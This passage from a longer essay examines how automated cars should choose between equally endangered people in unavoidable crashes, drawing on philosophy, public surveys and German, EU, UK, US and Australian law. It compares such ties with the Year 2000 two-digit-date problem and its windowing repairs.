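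The philosopher Jason Millar thinks the problem is who makes the choice. In his tunnel problem, described in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), a child trips in front of an automated car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either kill the child or hit the wall and kill its only passenger. Millar argues that designers could settle this only arbitrarily, and that by imposing their answer they would treat the passenger as a paternalistic doctor treats a patient. He would let users set their preference beforehand, at least for the most serious choices.

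This may suit a passenger who is willing to die for a child. It is harder to defend when the passenger would rather the child died, because that choice, unlike a patient's refusal of treatment, would kill someone else. It does not help with the two adults, since neither is using the car and they would ask it to steer in opposite directions.

### When the people in danger differ in liability

This section has so far assumed a tie. One condition of the tie is that none of the people is responsible for being in danger, which Bradley (2009) makes explicit when he sets out Taurek's problem in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*. On a road, somebody is often responsible for the danger they are in.

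Kauppinen builds his account of crash choices on this fact. In his case "Reckless", three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop. She can hit the three or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work after lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer at Sven, even though steering at him would put fewer lives at risk, because the students have made themselves liable to harm. Being liable means that they have lost their right against being harmed in this way, but not that they deserve the harm.

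On this account, people become liable if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their action might create such a danger, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden. In Kauppinen's contrasting case, misleading signs send three marathon runners the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier in front of a car, reasonably believing that the road is closed to traffic. Like the students, they caused the danger, but they could not have known that they would, so they are not liable. The three runners and the single pedestrian therefore have equal rights, and the driver should steer towards the pedestrian.

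A choice between equal harms can have a right answer if the people involved differ in liability. If one adult in the narrow street ran out for a dare and the other was fleeing an attacker, the car should spare the one who was fleeing rather than choose at random, even if their injuries would be equally bad.

Kauppinen also finds a use for chance where liability differs only slightly. In one example, Jerry's well-maintained automated car goes out of control through freak circumstances and must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry is slightly liable because he chose to travel in a machine he knew could endanger others. Kauppinen suggests that the car might draw lots with unequal chances, perhaps 4/5 that it risks Jerry's life and 1/5 that it risks Janey's. A car could do this easily, though no human driver could. An investigator would then need the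 record of the draw, since a correctly working car would still steer at Janey one time in five.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that someone in Jerry's position did only what other users of automated cars do and was unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability, because the issue is who should bear a harm that Jerry's choice made foreseeable. His answer is more convincing for a car's owner than for a robotaxi passenger. A passenger without another way home at night may have had no reasonable alternative, and would then not be liable under Kauppinen's own conditions.

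In practice, a car would have to judge people's states of mind as well as who caused the danger, because the lost runners caused it too. Kauppinen concedes that this looks impossible for present and near-future systems. He takes that as a reason to restrict automated driving where cars and people mix closely, or to have humans take over there, though he would weigh it against the lives that automation saves. On his account, a car that draws lots between the daredevil and the fleeing adult does the wrong thing, but no programmer could have programmed it to recognise the difference. The fault is a performance limit, closer to a functional insufficiency than to a coding mistake.

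### The duty not to draw in a bystander

The engineer Chris Gerdes and his colleagues propose a standard that needs less information, based on the duty of care that road users owe one another. If someone breaches that duty and causes an emergency, the car should try not to hit that person, but it must not involve a bystander to do so. A car can apply much of this standard using lanes, kerbs and right of way, without judging why anyone acted as they did.

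The table compares three standards. The first counts only injuries and treats every injury as equally severe.

| The car must hit | Fewest injuries | Kauppinen's liability | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two adults who both stepped out carelessly | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| A careless adult in the road or an adult on the pavement | Tie | Adult in the road | Adult in the road |
| Three reckless students or one pedestrian on the footpath | Pedestrian | Students | Students |
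| Three misdirected runners or one pedestrian on the footpath | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Runners |

Liability and duty of care lead to different answers for the misdirected runners. Kauppinen asks whether the runners acted responsibly, and they did. The duty of care protects the pedestrian because the pedestrian had no part in the emergency until the car turned. It lets people on a footpath rely on being protected, but it also lets three people die because of a misleading sign, and the loss grows with the number of runners. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Lin defends inaction in the trolley problem, arguing that killing is worse than letting die. But he adds that defaulting to inaction has limits, for instance if the choice is between one person and ten.

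The adult on the pavement is the most useful comparison for someone judging a crash. If the maker's specification includes the duty of care and the planner chooses at random between that adult and the other one, the planner has a bug. If the specification counts only injuries, the random choice complies, and critics have to argue that the specification is at fault. They would have a good argument, because few people would accept that a pedestrian on the pavement should share the risk equally with someone who has just run into the road. In the original narrow-street case, both adults stepped out in the same way, so they remain tied under all three standards.

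### What people say they want

Much of this debate rests on intuitions about invented cases, so it matters how many people share them. The largest survey is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Dizikes reports in *A self-driving car can choose who dies in a fatal crash* that it had more than 2 million participants from over 200 countries. They saw a series of unavoidable crashes and chose which of two outcomes the car should bring about in each. The crashes varied in the number, age and sex of the victims, among other things. Overall, participants preferred to spare more people over fewer and the young over the old.

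The Moral Machine made participants choose one of two outcomes, so someone who thought that a man and a woman should have the same chance of being spared had no way to say so. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman describe forced choice as an important methodological flaw that critics have found in such studies. Bigman and the psychologist Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that many participants prefer to treat people equally when researchers offer that as a third option. This result weakens any claim that the Moral Machine shows public support for choosing victims by age or sex.

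A requirement to treat people equally gives less support to random draws than it may seem to, because "equally" can mean several things. A car could treat two people equally by drawing lots, by following a fixed rule that ignores who they are, or by braking in a straight line in every case. In the narrow street, braking in a straight line would be equal treatment, but the car would hit both adults.

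In Robohub's 2014 poll, which addressed chance more directly, participants chose it over an informed decision. They were readers of a robotics website who chose to take part, so their answers cannot represent the public's. The result is still surprising because the two motorcyclists do not face equal harm. Those who chose chance apparently preferred that the car ignore a difference that affects who survives.

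Other surveys suggest that people accept some risk to the car's own occupants. The AA's *Life or death decisions for autonomous vehicles* asked about two children who run in front of an automated car carrying one passenger and travelling too fast to stop. 54% wanted the car to swerve into the back of a parked lorry, 5% wanted it to carry straight on, and 40% preferred not to say. Some of that 40% may have wanted the car not to choose, and others may have found every option unacceptable, but the poll could not distinguish between them because it offered no random option.

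Krügel ran a representative survey in Germany on ordinary traffic rather than fatal crashes. Participants used an interactive display to set how an automated car should manoeuvre among other road users. Their preferences deviated significantly from mere collision avoidance, and they were willing to take on risk to benefit others. This fits Kauppinen's view that users should bear the larger share of the risk, although people may be more generous on a screen than in a car. Azim Shariff, a Moral Machine researcher, told Scientific American that nobody knows how preferences in an online game translate into actual behaviour.

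In a survey designed for ties, researchers would describe two people with no relevant differences and ask whether the car should always choose the same side, choose at random or follow a written rule. They could then tell participants that they were the person the car hit and ask whether they still accepted the method.

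## What vehicle and traffic law require in the unavoidable case

Vehicle and traffic law already limits how a car may choose between people. These limits are part of the car's specification even when the maker's documents omit them, so a car that follows all of those documents but breaks a legal limit still fails the specification test. No jurisdiction has a rule for the exact case of the two adults. Germany and the European Union come closest, and most of their rules go back to a 2017 German report.

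### The German ethical rules of 2017

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. It wrote twenty rules for the German transport minister. The rules are not law, but the legislature later drew on them.

Rule 5 requires makers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. Its listed means include better brakes, warning signals for people at risk, defensive driving and limiting the cars to traffic environments they can control. Under this rule, the narrow-street car's main problem is its speed of 50 km/h.

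Rule 8 covers dilemmas that arise anyway. The commission concluded that a decision between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, so nobody can standardise such decisions or program them to be "ethically unquestionable". Its main reason comes from criminal law. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, knowing all the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to write a general rule beforehand.

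German lawyers have discussed how the law should treat a driver who can't avoid a collision for over a century. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether the law could punish the motorist for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not". Kohler's answer excuses the driver, but a programmer can't use it to decide which way a car should steer.

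A maker cannot use Rule 8 to justify leaving the unavoidable case out of the program, because the planner will output some path anyway. The rule also weakens any maker's claim to have found the one correct answer.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. In an interview for TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge applied the rule to a choice between a child and an older person. He said the car should not decide by age, and gave human dignity as the reason.

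The same rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but under it general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciled the two by looking at the time of programming, when nobody knows who the victims will be. Suppose one person stands on the left and two on the right, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the three. If the car always hits the smaller group, each person has a one-in-three chance of being the victim. If it tosses a coin, the chance is one in two. Everyone, including the eventual victim, therefore has a reason to prefer the first program. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

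The commission recognised that the argument holds only if the program lowers the risk equally for every road user. Someone who usually walks alone would be worse off under the program, because their chance of being hit in such encounters would rise from one half towards certainty.

The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. When several people are already in imminent danger, however, it seemed reasonable to the commission to take the course that kills the fewest people, though its members could not fully agree and asked for further study. The narrow street is such a case, since both adults are already in the car's path and steering left endangers nobody new. The commission therefore left unresolved whether the car should hit one adult instead of both, and its rules give no reason to prefer either adult.

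### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

The German government proposed rules for driverless vehicles in a bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Parliament adopted it with changes on 20 May 2021 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act sets out what a driverless vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Under the bill, the manufacturer must give the authorities a binding declaration that its vehicle meets these requirements.

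The second item in the list covers dilemmas, but it begins with a duty to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. Those rules require drivers to adapt their speed to visibility and traffic, so the narrow-street car may have broken the law before anyone stepped out, even if it was driving at the speed limit. The drafters also said that a car's approved operating area cannot include places where the car cannot obey the rules.

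The item requires an accident-avoidance system with three properties. Under clause (a), the system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. Because this requirement applies to the design, one bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. In the narrow-street case, clause (a) requires the car to brake and, on its most natural reading, to hit one adult instead of both.

Clause (b) applies when the car must damage one of several legal interests, such as property or life. The car has to take their importance into account and put human life first. For example, it should hit a parked van if that spares a pedestrian and endangers nobody else. The Ethics Commission, which had recommended the same priority, noted that it could have bad results if the damaged property were a road tanker that then spilled its oil. The Commission kept the rule because cars could follow it with existing technology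 and it would help in most accidents. Clause (b) doesn't help to choose between the two adults, since the interest at stake is the same for both.

When the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, clause (c) requires the system to give no further weight to personal characteristics. A maker would have a weak case that the clause lets it choose by age in a slow collision that threatens only broken bones, because the drafters based the rules on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and physical integrity as well as on the right to life. At 23 km/h, the narrow-street car could also kill someone.

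A car can break clause (c) without an explicit rule about age. Older people are more likely to die from a given impact, so a cost function that used age to estimate severity would make the car steer towards the younger adult. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner avoids this by leaving age and sex out of its harm estimates. It is less clear whether the clause covers helmets, because a helmet affects survival but is equipment, and the drafters' examples are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution.

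German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people, so an automated car has to recognise them and cannot ignore age entirely. It must use information about age when it sets its speed but disregard it when it chooses between two people. The mirror-image test for learned planners also applies here. If a child and an adult swap places and the car still steers toward the same person, a personal characteristic is probably affecting the choice.

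In Germany, a driverless car cannot pass the decision to a human. It must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving function from outside the car or approve an unusual manoeuvre. But according to the German government, the car must handle sudden disturbances on the road without the supervisor.

The bill also required the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. These data included speed, acceleration, weather and software version, but not the scores the software gave each possible path, so they would not show whether a forbidden characteristic had decided the choice.

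### The EU, the UN and the United Kingdom

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must detect the risk of a collision, brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. If every option puts someone's life at risk, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also must not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

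Under the regulation, the car's strategy should also take the vulnerability of road users into account, which section 1e does not require. This could conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, because a frail pedestrian is more vulnerable than a fit one. The two provisions are compatible if "vulnerability" refers to the kind of road user, such as a cyclist rather than a car occupant. Under that reading, the two adults are equally vulnerable.

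The European Commission's expert group had taken a less direct approach in 2020, advising in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a car's behaviour in a dilemma may be ethical if it results from how the car always distributes risk. A car distributes risk when, for example, it decides how much room to leave a cyclist and an oncoming lorry. If it does this fairly in everyday driving, the group was willing to accept what the same method does in the rare case where a crash is unavoidable. But in an exact tie, a fair distribution of risk gives the two adults equal weight, so it doesn't select a side.

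In January 2026, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not have governed a crash in the autumn of 2026. The draft relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A test of overall risk would not distinguish between two cars that differ only in which of the adults they hit, because both pose the same risk.

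The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and making roads safer overall. The Act itself contains no rule on personal characteristics or the number of victims. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

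### The United States and Australia

No American federal or state rule specifies how an automated car must choose between people when a crash is unavoidable. Federal safety standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. In 2016 the federal regulator published guidance asking manufacturers to explain how their cars handle ethical conflicts, but it dropped the topic when it replaced the guidance a year later.

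Arizona's 2021 law, which is typical of state laws, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and, if its driving system fails, to reach a "minimal risk condition", one that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. In the narrow street, the driving system has not failed, and the car has no time to reach such a condition before it hits someone. Failing to brake would still violate traffic law or be grounds for action under the recall and liability rules that apply to every vehicle.

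Australia's National Transport Commission considered a separate ethical criterion in 2018 and rejected it. The commission thought its safety criteria already covered most of the same issues and that another criterion could conflict with them. It conceded that the safety criteria might not help with a car's decisions about human lives, but held that nobody could program such decisions.

Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues disagree in *Government’s Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. In their example, a motorcyclist is following an automated car closely on a highway when a child appears between parked cars. Braking would kill the motorcyclist, and driving on would hit the child. They argue that a car could meet every safety criterion and still not be programmed to resolve this choice, and that different makes might react differently to the same scene.

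They want a mandatory ethical criterion even if nobody can agree on what the car should do. Such a criterion would not settle the choice between the two adults, but it could oblige makers to disclose their priorities, including any tie-breaking rule, so that the regulator could check them for bias.

### The two adults under these rules

The table applies three of the laws to the narrow street. It covers only what the car does after the adults step out, not its speed before that.

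| What the car does | German Road Traffic Act | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UK Act's careful-driver standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and steers at either adult, by list order or by lot | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms |
| Brakes and steers at the older adult because of age | Breach | Breach | No express rule |
| Brakes but goes straight on and hits both | Probably a breach | Probably a breach | Depends on what a careful driver could have done |
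| Does not brake | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The third row differs because the British standard compares the car with a careful human driver. With a second to react, such a driver might well brake in a straight line and hit both adults, and few people would blame the driver. The German and EU rules set duties to reduce harm or minimise risk, regardless of what a human could manage.

In the first row, the car chooses arbitrarily between two adults because the law excludes the reasons for preferring one of them. The car may not consider their age, sex or constitution. Their lives are the same legal interest, there is one adult on each side, and neither is a passenger. Anyone who calls the choice a bug has to name the reason the car should have acted on, and in Germany and the EU it would be illegal for the car to use the most obvious ones.

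Neither the German nor the EU rules specify how the car should make an arbitrary choice, whether by list order or by a random draw. The Ethics Commission's condition that a program should reduce risk for everyone equally was about numbers of victims, but it would also count against a fleet that always hit the person on its right.

### The number of victims and the passenger

The main criticism of these laws is that they do not specify what a car should do when the options do differ. Section 1e contains the ban on weighing personal characteristics, but not the commission's rules against offsetting victims and against sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. It also does not expressly require the car to protect the larger group. If five people are ahead of a car and one is beside its path, makers have to decide whether it should swerve.

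Critics argue that the state cannot let companies decide how a car chooses in an unavoidable accident, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to protect life. They also object to leaving the choice to chance. If a car had to hit either five people or one, choosing at random with equal odds would kill three people on average, compared with one if it always spared the larger group.

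The German legislature had constitutional reasons for caution. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. Critics reply that shooting down an airliner would almost certainly kill known people, whereas a driving program works with probabilities and covers road users who all share the danger.

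The German government also gave a more practical reason. It considered detailed rules for individual dilemmas unworkable, because any list would have gaps and any judgement made in advance would be incomplete, so it preferred to give programmers an abstract framework. This is a good reason not to list crash scenarios, but it does not explain why the law leaves out the number of victims. A sentence about numbers would have been no more detailed than the one about personal characteristics.

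The passenger's position is partly settled. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving declined to put the occupant's safety below that of others as a general rule, although it held that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. It discussed a car on a hillside road that can either hit several children or drive over a cliff with its occupant. A human driver may choose to die for the children, but if a programmer makes that choice, someone else has decided that the occupant should die. The commission did not think the state should impose a duty to die for others.

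A Mercedes representative had meanwhile said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. A German ordinance of 2022 ruled this out in terms similar to the EU regulation's, barring cars from ranking people outside below those inside. Neither text requires a car to put the people outside first, so a robotaxi could comply with both by choosing at random between its passenger and a pedestrian, or by always sparing the pedestrian.

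## How far the Year 2000 problem is a fair comparison

Programs that stored the year as two digits met their specifications, yet as 2000 approached nearly everyone called them buggy. This Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, seems to support people who think the narrow-street car has a bug, because it suggests that software can meet its specification and still need fixing. How well the comparison holds depends on what was wrong with the dates and whether an arbitrary choice between two adults is wrong in a similar way.

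### The missing century

Suppose a program stores a person's birth year, 1985, as 85. In 1999 it correctly calculates the person's age as 99 − 85 = 14. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 85 = −85, although the person is 15. The result is exactly 100 too low because the century is the only information missing.

Some programs stopped when they met such a date, and others carried on with the wrong result. The computer scientist Peter Neumann (2020) lists many examples in *Y2K Redux*. A single credit card that expired in "00" crashed one shop's entire computer system. A Nevada man who registered his car late received a bill for $378,426.25, including interest since 1900.

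Programmers had left out the century mainly to save space. Businesses often stored their early data on 80-column punched cards, so two more digits for each date would have used 2.5% of a card. The IBM 1401, a popular business computer of the 1960s, came with as little as 2 kilobytes of memory, and the century digits of 1,000 dates would have filled it. Even in 1975, a kilobyte of memory cost from $10 to more than $100.

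They also expected somebody to replace the programs before long. Alan Greenspan had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1998, when he was chairman of the US central bank, he said he had been proud of the space he saved and that it had never occurred to him that the programs would last more than a few years.

### Who saw it coming

Bob Bemer, a programmer, noticed the problem in 1958 while working on software for family trees. He tried for the next twenty years to interest other programmers, IBM, the US government and the international standards organisation, without success. The designers of Multics, an operating system that Neumann worked on, were certain in 1965 that two-digit years would fail in 2000. They gave their system a 71-bit field for date and time, enough to count microseconds for tens of millions of years. Magazines wrote about the problem from 1970. By 1987 the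 New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent more than $20 million on it and hired 100 programmers.

Much of Y2K was therefore a known problem that organisations postponed, contrary to the common view that nobody anticipated it, though awareness varied a lot. From 1997 Neumann sat on an advisory council to the US Congress's audit office, which graded government bodies on their progress every quarter. He recalls that the Defense Department usually got an F or a D−, even in the last quarter.

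### A bug from the start, or a sound decision kept too long

A company might have written a payroll program in 1970 and planned to use it for ten years. The program would have handled every date correctly until its planned replacement in 1980. If the company had kept using it, the program would have failed in 2000 without any change to its code, because its specification relied on every year beginning with 19.

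On one reading, the program had a bug from the start. Neumann blames many Y2K failures on decades of short-sightedness, beginning with the way people specified requirements, and the engineers who built Multics did better in 1965. This reading works best for programs that handled long contracts. A thirty-year mortgage signed in 1970 ends in 2000, so a program that had to calculate its last payment date was wrong on its first day. Stockbrokers took up the problem in the 1980s because they dealt in bonds that matured after 2000.

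On the other reading, storing years as two digits was a sound decision that people kept too long. This reading fits the payroll program better. The saving was real and harmed nobody for years, and the mistake was to keep using the program without checking the assumptions built into it. It is hard to say exactly when the decision became unsound, but it certainly was by the time a company planned to run the program past 1999.

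The two readings differ on who made the mistake and in which decade. Under both, the program needed repairing before 2000, but there is no such agreement that the car's choice between left and right needs repairing.

Like the use of two-digit years, a car's speed setting can be a sound decision that is kept too long. A limit of 50 km/h may have been reasonable while a maker's cars drove only on wide roads, but have become reckless once the service spread to streets where parked vans hide the pavement. However, companies that saved on storage usually paid for the repair themselves, while a maker that keeps an outdated speed setting gets a faster service and leaves the risk to pedestrians.

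### What Congress called it

The US Congress passed two laws on the problem, and neither settled whether two-digit years were a bug. The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998) refers to a "problem" and "resulting failures" in systems that are "not capable of recognizing certain dates". Congress had found that fear of lawsuits was keeping companies from sharing what they knew, so to encourage disclosure it limited the use of their statements in court. If a company labelled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, people suing the company generally could not use it to prove that its contents were true. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy. Government enforcement actions were exempt from these limits.

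Carmakers have a similar reason not to discuss ties, because a written tie-breaking rule could be used against them in court. A law modeled on the 1998 one would let them compare their rules without giving evidence to the people suing them, though injured pedestrians might reasonably object.

The *Y2K Act* (U.S. Congress, 1999), which set rules for the expected lawsuits, contains two standards. It defines a "Y2K failure" as a failure to process year-2000 dates, whatever the specification required, but a "material defect" as one that substantially prevents a product from working "as designed or according to its specifications". Read literally, a payroll program with two-digit years in its specification could have had a Y2K failure in January 2000 without having a material defect. A lawyer might answer that its designers meant it to calculate pay and it no longer could. The definition of a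 material defect affected which class actions could proceed. According to FindLaw's *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits*, a class action over a defective product could go ahead only if the court found that the alleged defect would be material for most members of the class.

The Act also excused some organisations for failures they could not avoid. If a Y2K failure caused such an organisation to miss certain federal monitoring or reporting requirements, it could escape the penalty by showing that it had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to anticipate and prevent the failure, and by reporting the lapse within 72 hours. It could not use this defence if it had failed to prepare or if there was an imminent threat to public health or safety. The European Commission's expert group later set a similar condition for cars in a dilemma.

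The precedent has an important limit, though, because the Y2K Act's compromises concerned lost money, and Congress excluded claims for personal injury and wrongful death.

### Two-digit years as a defective design

GTE, an American telephone company, spent about $350 million preparing its systems for the year 2000 and tried to recover the cost from its insurers. Its policies covered the corruption of computer data but excluded the cost of "making good defective design or specifications". They also excluded "inherent vice", which means a quality of the insured property that causes it to become damaged. In *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company* (Chertoff, 2004), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that both exclusions applied, and GTE lost.

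Judge Michael Chertoff, who wrote the opinion, agreed that the systems had not malfunctioned. They worked as their designers intended, but the design could not recognise dates in the 21st century. GTE argued that two-digit years had been normal practice in the industry, complied with government regulation and were necessary for exchanging data with other systems. Chertoff replied that, even if all this was true, the design had an "imperfection or shortcoming", which is how a legal dictionary defines "defective". He wrote that an aeroplane that cannot take off is defective even if its builders followed the specifications. The exclusion also explicitly mentioned specifications, so showing that its systems had met theirs did not help GTE.

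GTE also claimed that part of the danger came from outside systems that exchanged data with its computers. Chertoff compared this to blaming the road when a badly designed car loses its tyres at 10 miles per hour, or blaming the water when a dam collapses at an entirely predictable level. GTE's software was meant to process dates, including those of a new century, just as a dam is meant to hold water. Chertoff relied partly on *Port of Seattle v. Lexington* (2002), in which a Washington state court reasoned that the arrival of 1 January 2000 would have caused no loss without the two-digit code.

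The holding is narrower than the phrase "defective design" makes it sound. The court was interpreting an insurance contract, and Chertoff expressly set aside whether the design was defective under product liability law. He noted that industry standards and a feasible alternative design may be relevant there. The parties' interests were also unusual, since GTE wanted its own systems to be found free of defects so that it could collect on the insurance.

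The opinion is still useful as an argument about the narrow street. A city car is built to drive where people step out from behind parked vans, just as a dam is built to hold back water. If the car cannot stop for them, its design has a shortcoming, whatever the specification allowed. The argument doesn't apply to the choice between the two adults. An aeroplane that cannot take off falls short of others that can, but no other planner could have made the right choice between left and right. The car also passes the Washington court's test, since it would have hit somebody even with a tie-breaking rule.

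### A repair that moved the limit

The thorough repair was to store years as four digits, which meant rewriting programs and often converting old data as well. Many organisations chose a quicker one called windowing, which leaves the data alone and adds a rule for guessing the century. With a cut-off of 20, the rule for a two-digit year yy is:

yy < 20 → the year is 2000 + yy

yy ≥ 20 → the year is 1900 + yy

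In 2000 the program reads 00 as 2000 and 85 as 1985, so it gives the person's age as 15. In 2020 it reads 20 as 1920, so it gives the age as 1920 − 1985 = −65, which is again 100 too low.

*Is the Y2K bug alive after all*, by the security company Sophos, explains that a later cut-off adds years to the end of a program's date window but removes the same number from the beginning. With a cut-off of 20, someone born in 1915 is treated as born in 2015, which makes them −15 years old in 2000. This made no difference to programs that never handled such early dates, but in a pension system it would have produced the wrong age for anyone born before 1920.

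O'Gara (2020) cites a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 used windowing. She also quotes Dylan Mulvin, who calls windowing the worst possible solution because it "kicked the problem down the road". According to Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020), the theory was that the programs would be out of use before the window closed, the same assumption the original programmers had made. Grossman (2020) thinks it unfair to call the repair lazy. Some systems could not be shut down long enough for a rewrite, and the people who understood others were gone, so windowing may often have been the only option.

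Some of these repairs failed when they reached their built-in time limits. Neumann reports that 95 of 120 trains in Hamburg were still out of service on 2 January 2020, which he attributes to windowing. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* warned customers of a related fault in the company's data-analysis software. A temporary repair to Neumann's own mail system lasted only until 1 January 2001.

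Neumann also counts New York's parking meters, about 14,000 of which stopped taking cards at the start of 2020, but this example is doubtful. The New York City Department of Transportation's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020) quotes the supplier, Flowbird, blaming an anti-fraud setting. NY1 (2020), a local news channel, reported that the payment software was configured to end on 1 January 2020 and that the supplier had never changed the date. Such an end date would also be an old assumption that nobody checked in time, but it may have had nothing to do with two-digit years.

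### Point by point

The table compares the date fault with two features of the narrow-street case, the car's speed and its choice between the adults.

| | Two-digit years | Driving at 50 km/h past parked vans | Going left or right in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the makers foresee the case? | Yes, to the day | Yes, but not where or when | Yes, as a type of case |
| Is there a correct answer? | Yes | A range of defensible speeds | No |
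| Can a tester reproduce it? | Yes, by changing the clock | Yes, in simulation | The scene, but not always the choice |
| Can the maker repair it? | Yes | Yes, at the cost of slower trips | A change affects who is hurt, not how many |
| Do all copies fail at once? | Mostly | No | No |

The second row matters most. Anyone can work out that a person born in 1985 turns 15 in 2000, so a tester who sees −85 knows that the program is wrong and what it should have printed. If the car goes left in an exact tie, the tester can't tell whether the program is wrong or what the car should have done.

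A few date problems do resemble near ties. Neumann mentions a 102-year-old who received a birthday card meant for two-year-olds. No program can tell a person of 102 from a child of two using only the last two digits of the birth year. A correct answer exists, but the stored data do not contain it, just as one adult may be at slightly less risk than the other even though the sensors cannot measure the difference. Windowing picks the century by a fixed rule, which is a reasonable default when one reading is much more likely. But the rule treats the same people wrongly every time, as a fixed list order does in a planner. A pension office could correct the error by asking for a birth certificate, while a planner with a second to act has nothing comparable to check.

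The date fault was simple to reproduce in principle, but testing for it sometimes caused harm. Neumann lists one test that released sewage in Los Angeles. Repairs also caused problems, such as a Y2K upgrade at London Electricity that left 2,000 customers without power for days. The repairs were still worth making because the untouched programs would certainly have gone wrong. In a tie, where the possible accidents are equally bad, a maker that rewrites the planner risks new mistakes and at best injures a different person.

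It is also hard to prove what the repairs achieved. Organisations spent more than $250 billion worldwide, according to a newspaper report that Chertoff cites, and no catastrophe followed. Neumann insists that many critical systems would have failed without the work, while critics point out that countries that did little also had few problems. A carmaker whose cars slow down beside parked vans would find it similarly hard to prove that the precaution worked, because no one records dilemmas that never arise.

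On the last point in the table, the two kinds of failure differ in how much warning they give. The year 2000 reached every copy of a program within a day. Similarly, according to Computing's *Splunk warning over Y2K-style bug set to hit all versions*, the 2020 fault affected every unpatched copy on every operating system. Some Year 2000 failures came years early, because credit cards and contracts already ran past 1999. A fleet of cars also shares its software, but its ties would occur one at a time in different streets, so the maker can learn from the first crash before the second, although there is no deadline to force the work.

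### Overlooked, postponed or left open

A specification can have a gap for at least three reasons: nobody thought of the case, somebody thought of it and put it off, or somebody considered it and decided to leave it open. Y2K was a mixture of the first two. The gaps that led robotaxis to miss smoke or drive into flooded streets may be examples of the first. They also resemble the date fault in that there was a correct answer, a tester could recreate the hazard, and an update could repair the whole fleet. The Y2K comparison therefore fits overlooked hazards much better than it fits ties.

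No maker can now claim that ties are an unforeseen problem. Noah Goodall's papers, Patrick Lin's article in Wired and Robohub's poll on the two motorcyclists all date from 2014, and the German ethics commission published its rules in 2017. A maker may not have foreseen the specific case of two adults stepping out from opposite sides at the same distance, but it could still foresee that ties would occur, just as Bemer could foresee that two-digit years would cause trouble without knowing which programs would fail.

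A maker that foresaw a case is answerable for what it decided, but it did not necessarily make a mistake. A maker that looked for a relevant difference between the two adults can defend leaving that choice open. Postponing a decision about speed is harder to defend, because a better answer was available all along. A reviewer should ask when the case first appears in the maker's documents, what the maker decided then, and whether it set a date to revisit the decision.

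GTE had an internal report on the problem in 1994, titled *Algorithmic Anarchy: Chaos in the Year 2000*, and set up an office to deal with it the next year. By 1996 it had estimated the cost at $361 million and listed possible sources of money. Chertoff points out that the list did not include insurance.

The insurers also had an argument that the court did not need to decide. All-risk insurance covers only losses that happen by chance, according to Cozen O'Connor, a law firm that represented one of the insurers, and the arrival of the year 2000 was not a matter of chance. A single tie involving a car is a matter of chance, because nobody can say which street it will happen on or who will be there. But a maker with a large enough fleet should expect some ties or near ties over enough years, and it can plan for them.

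## When regulators and courts call a gap a defect

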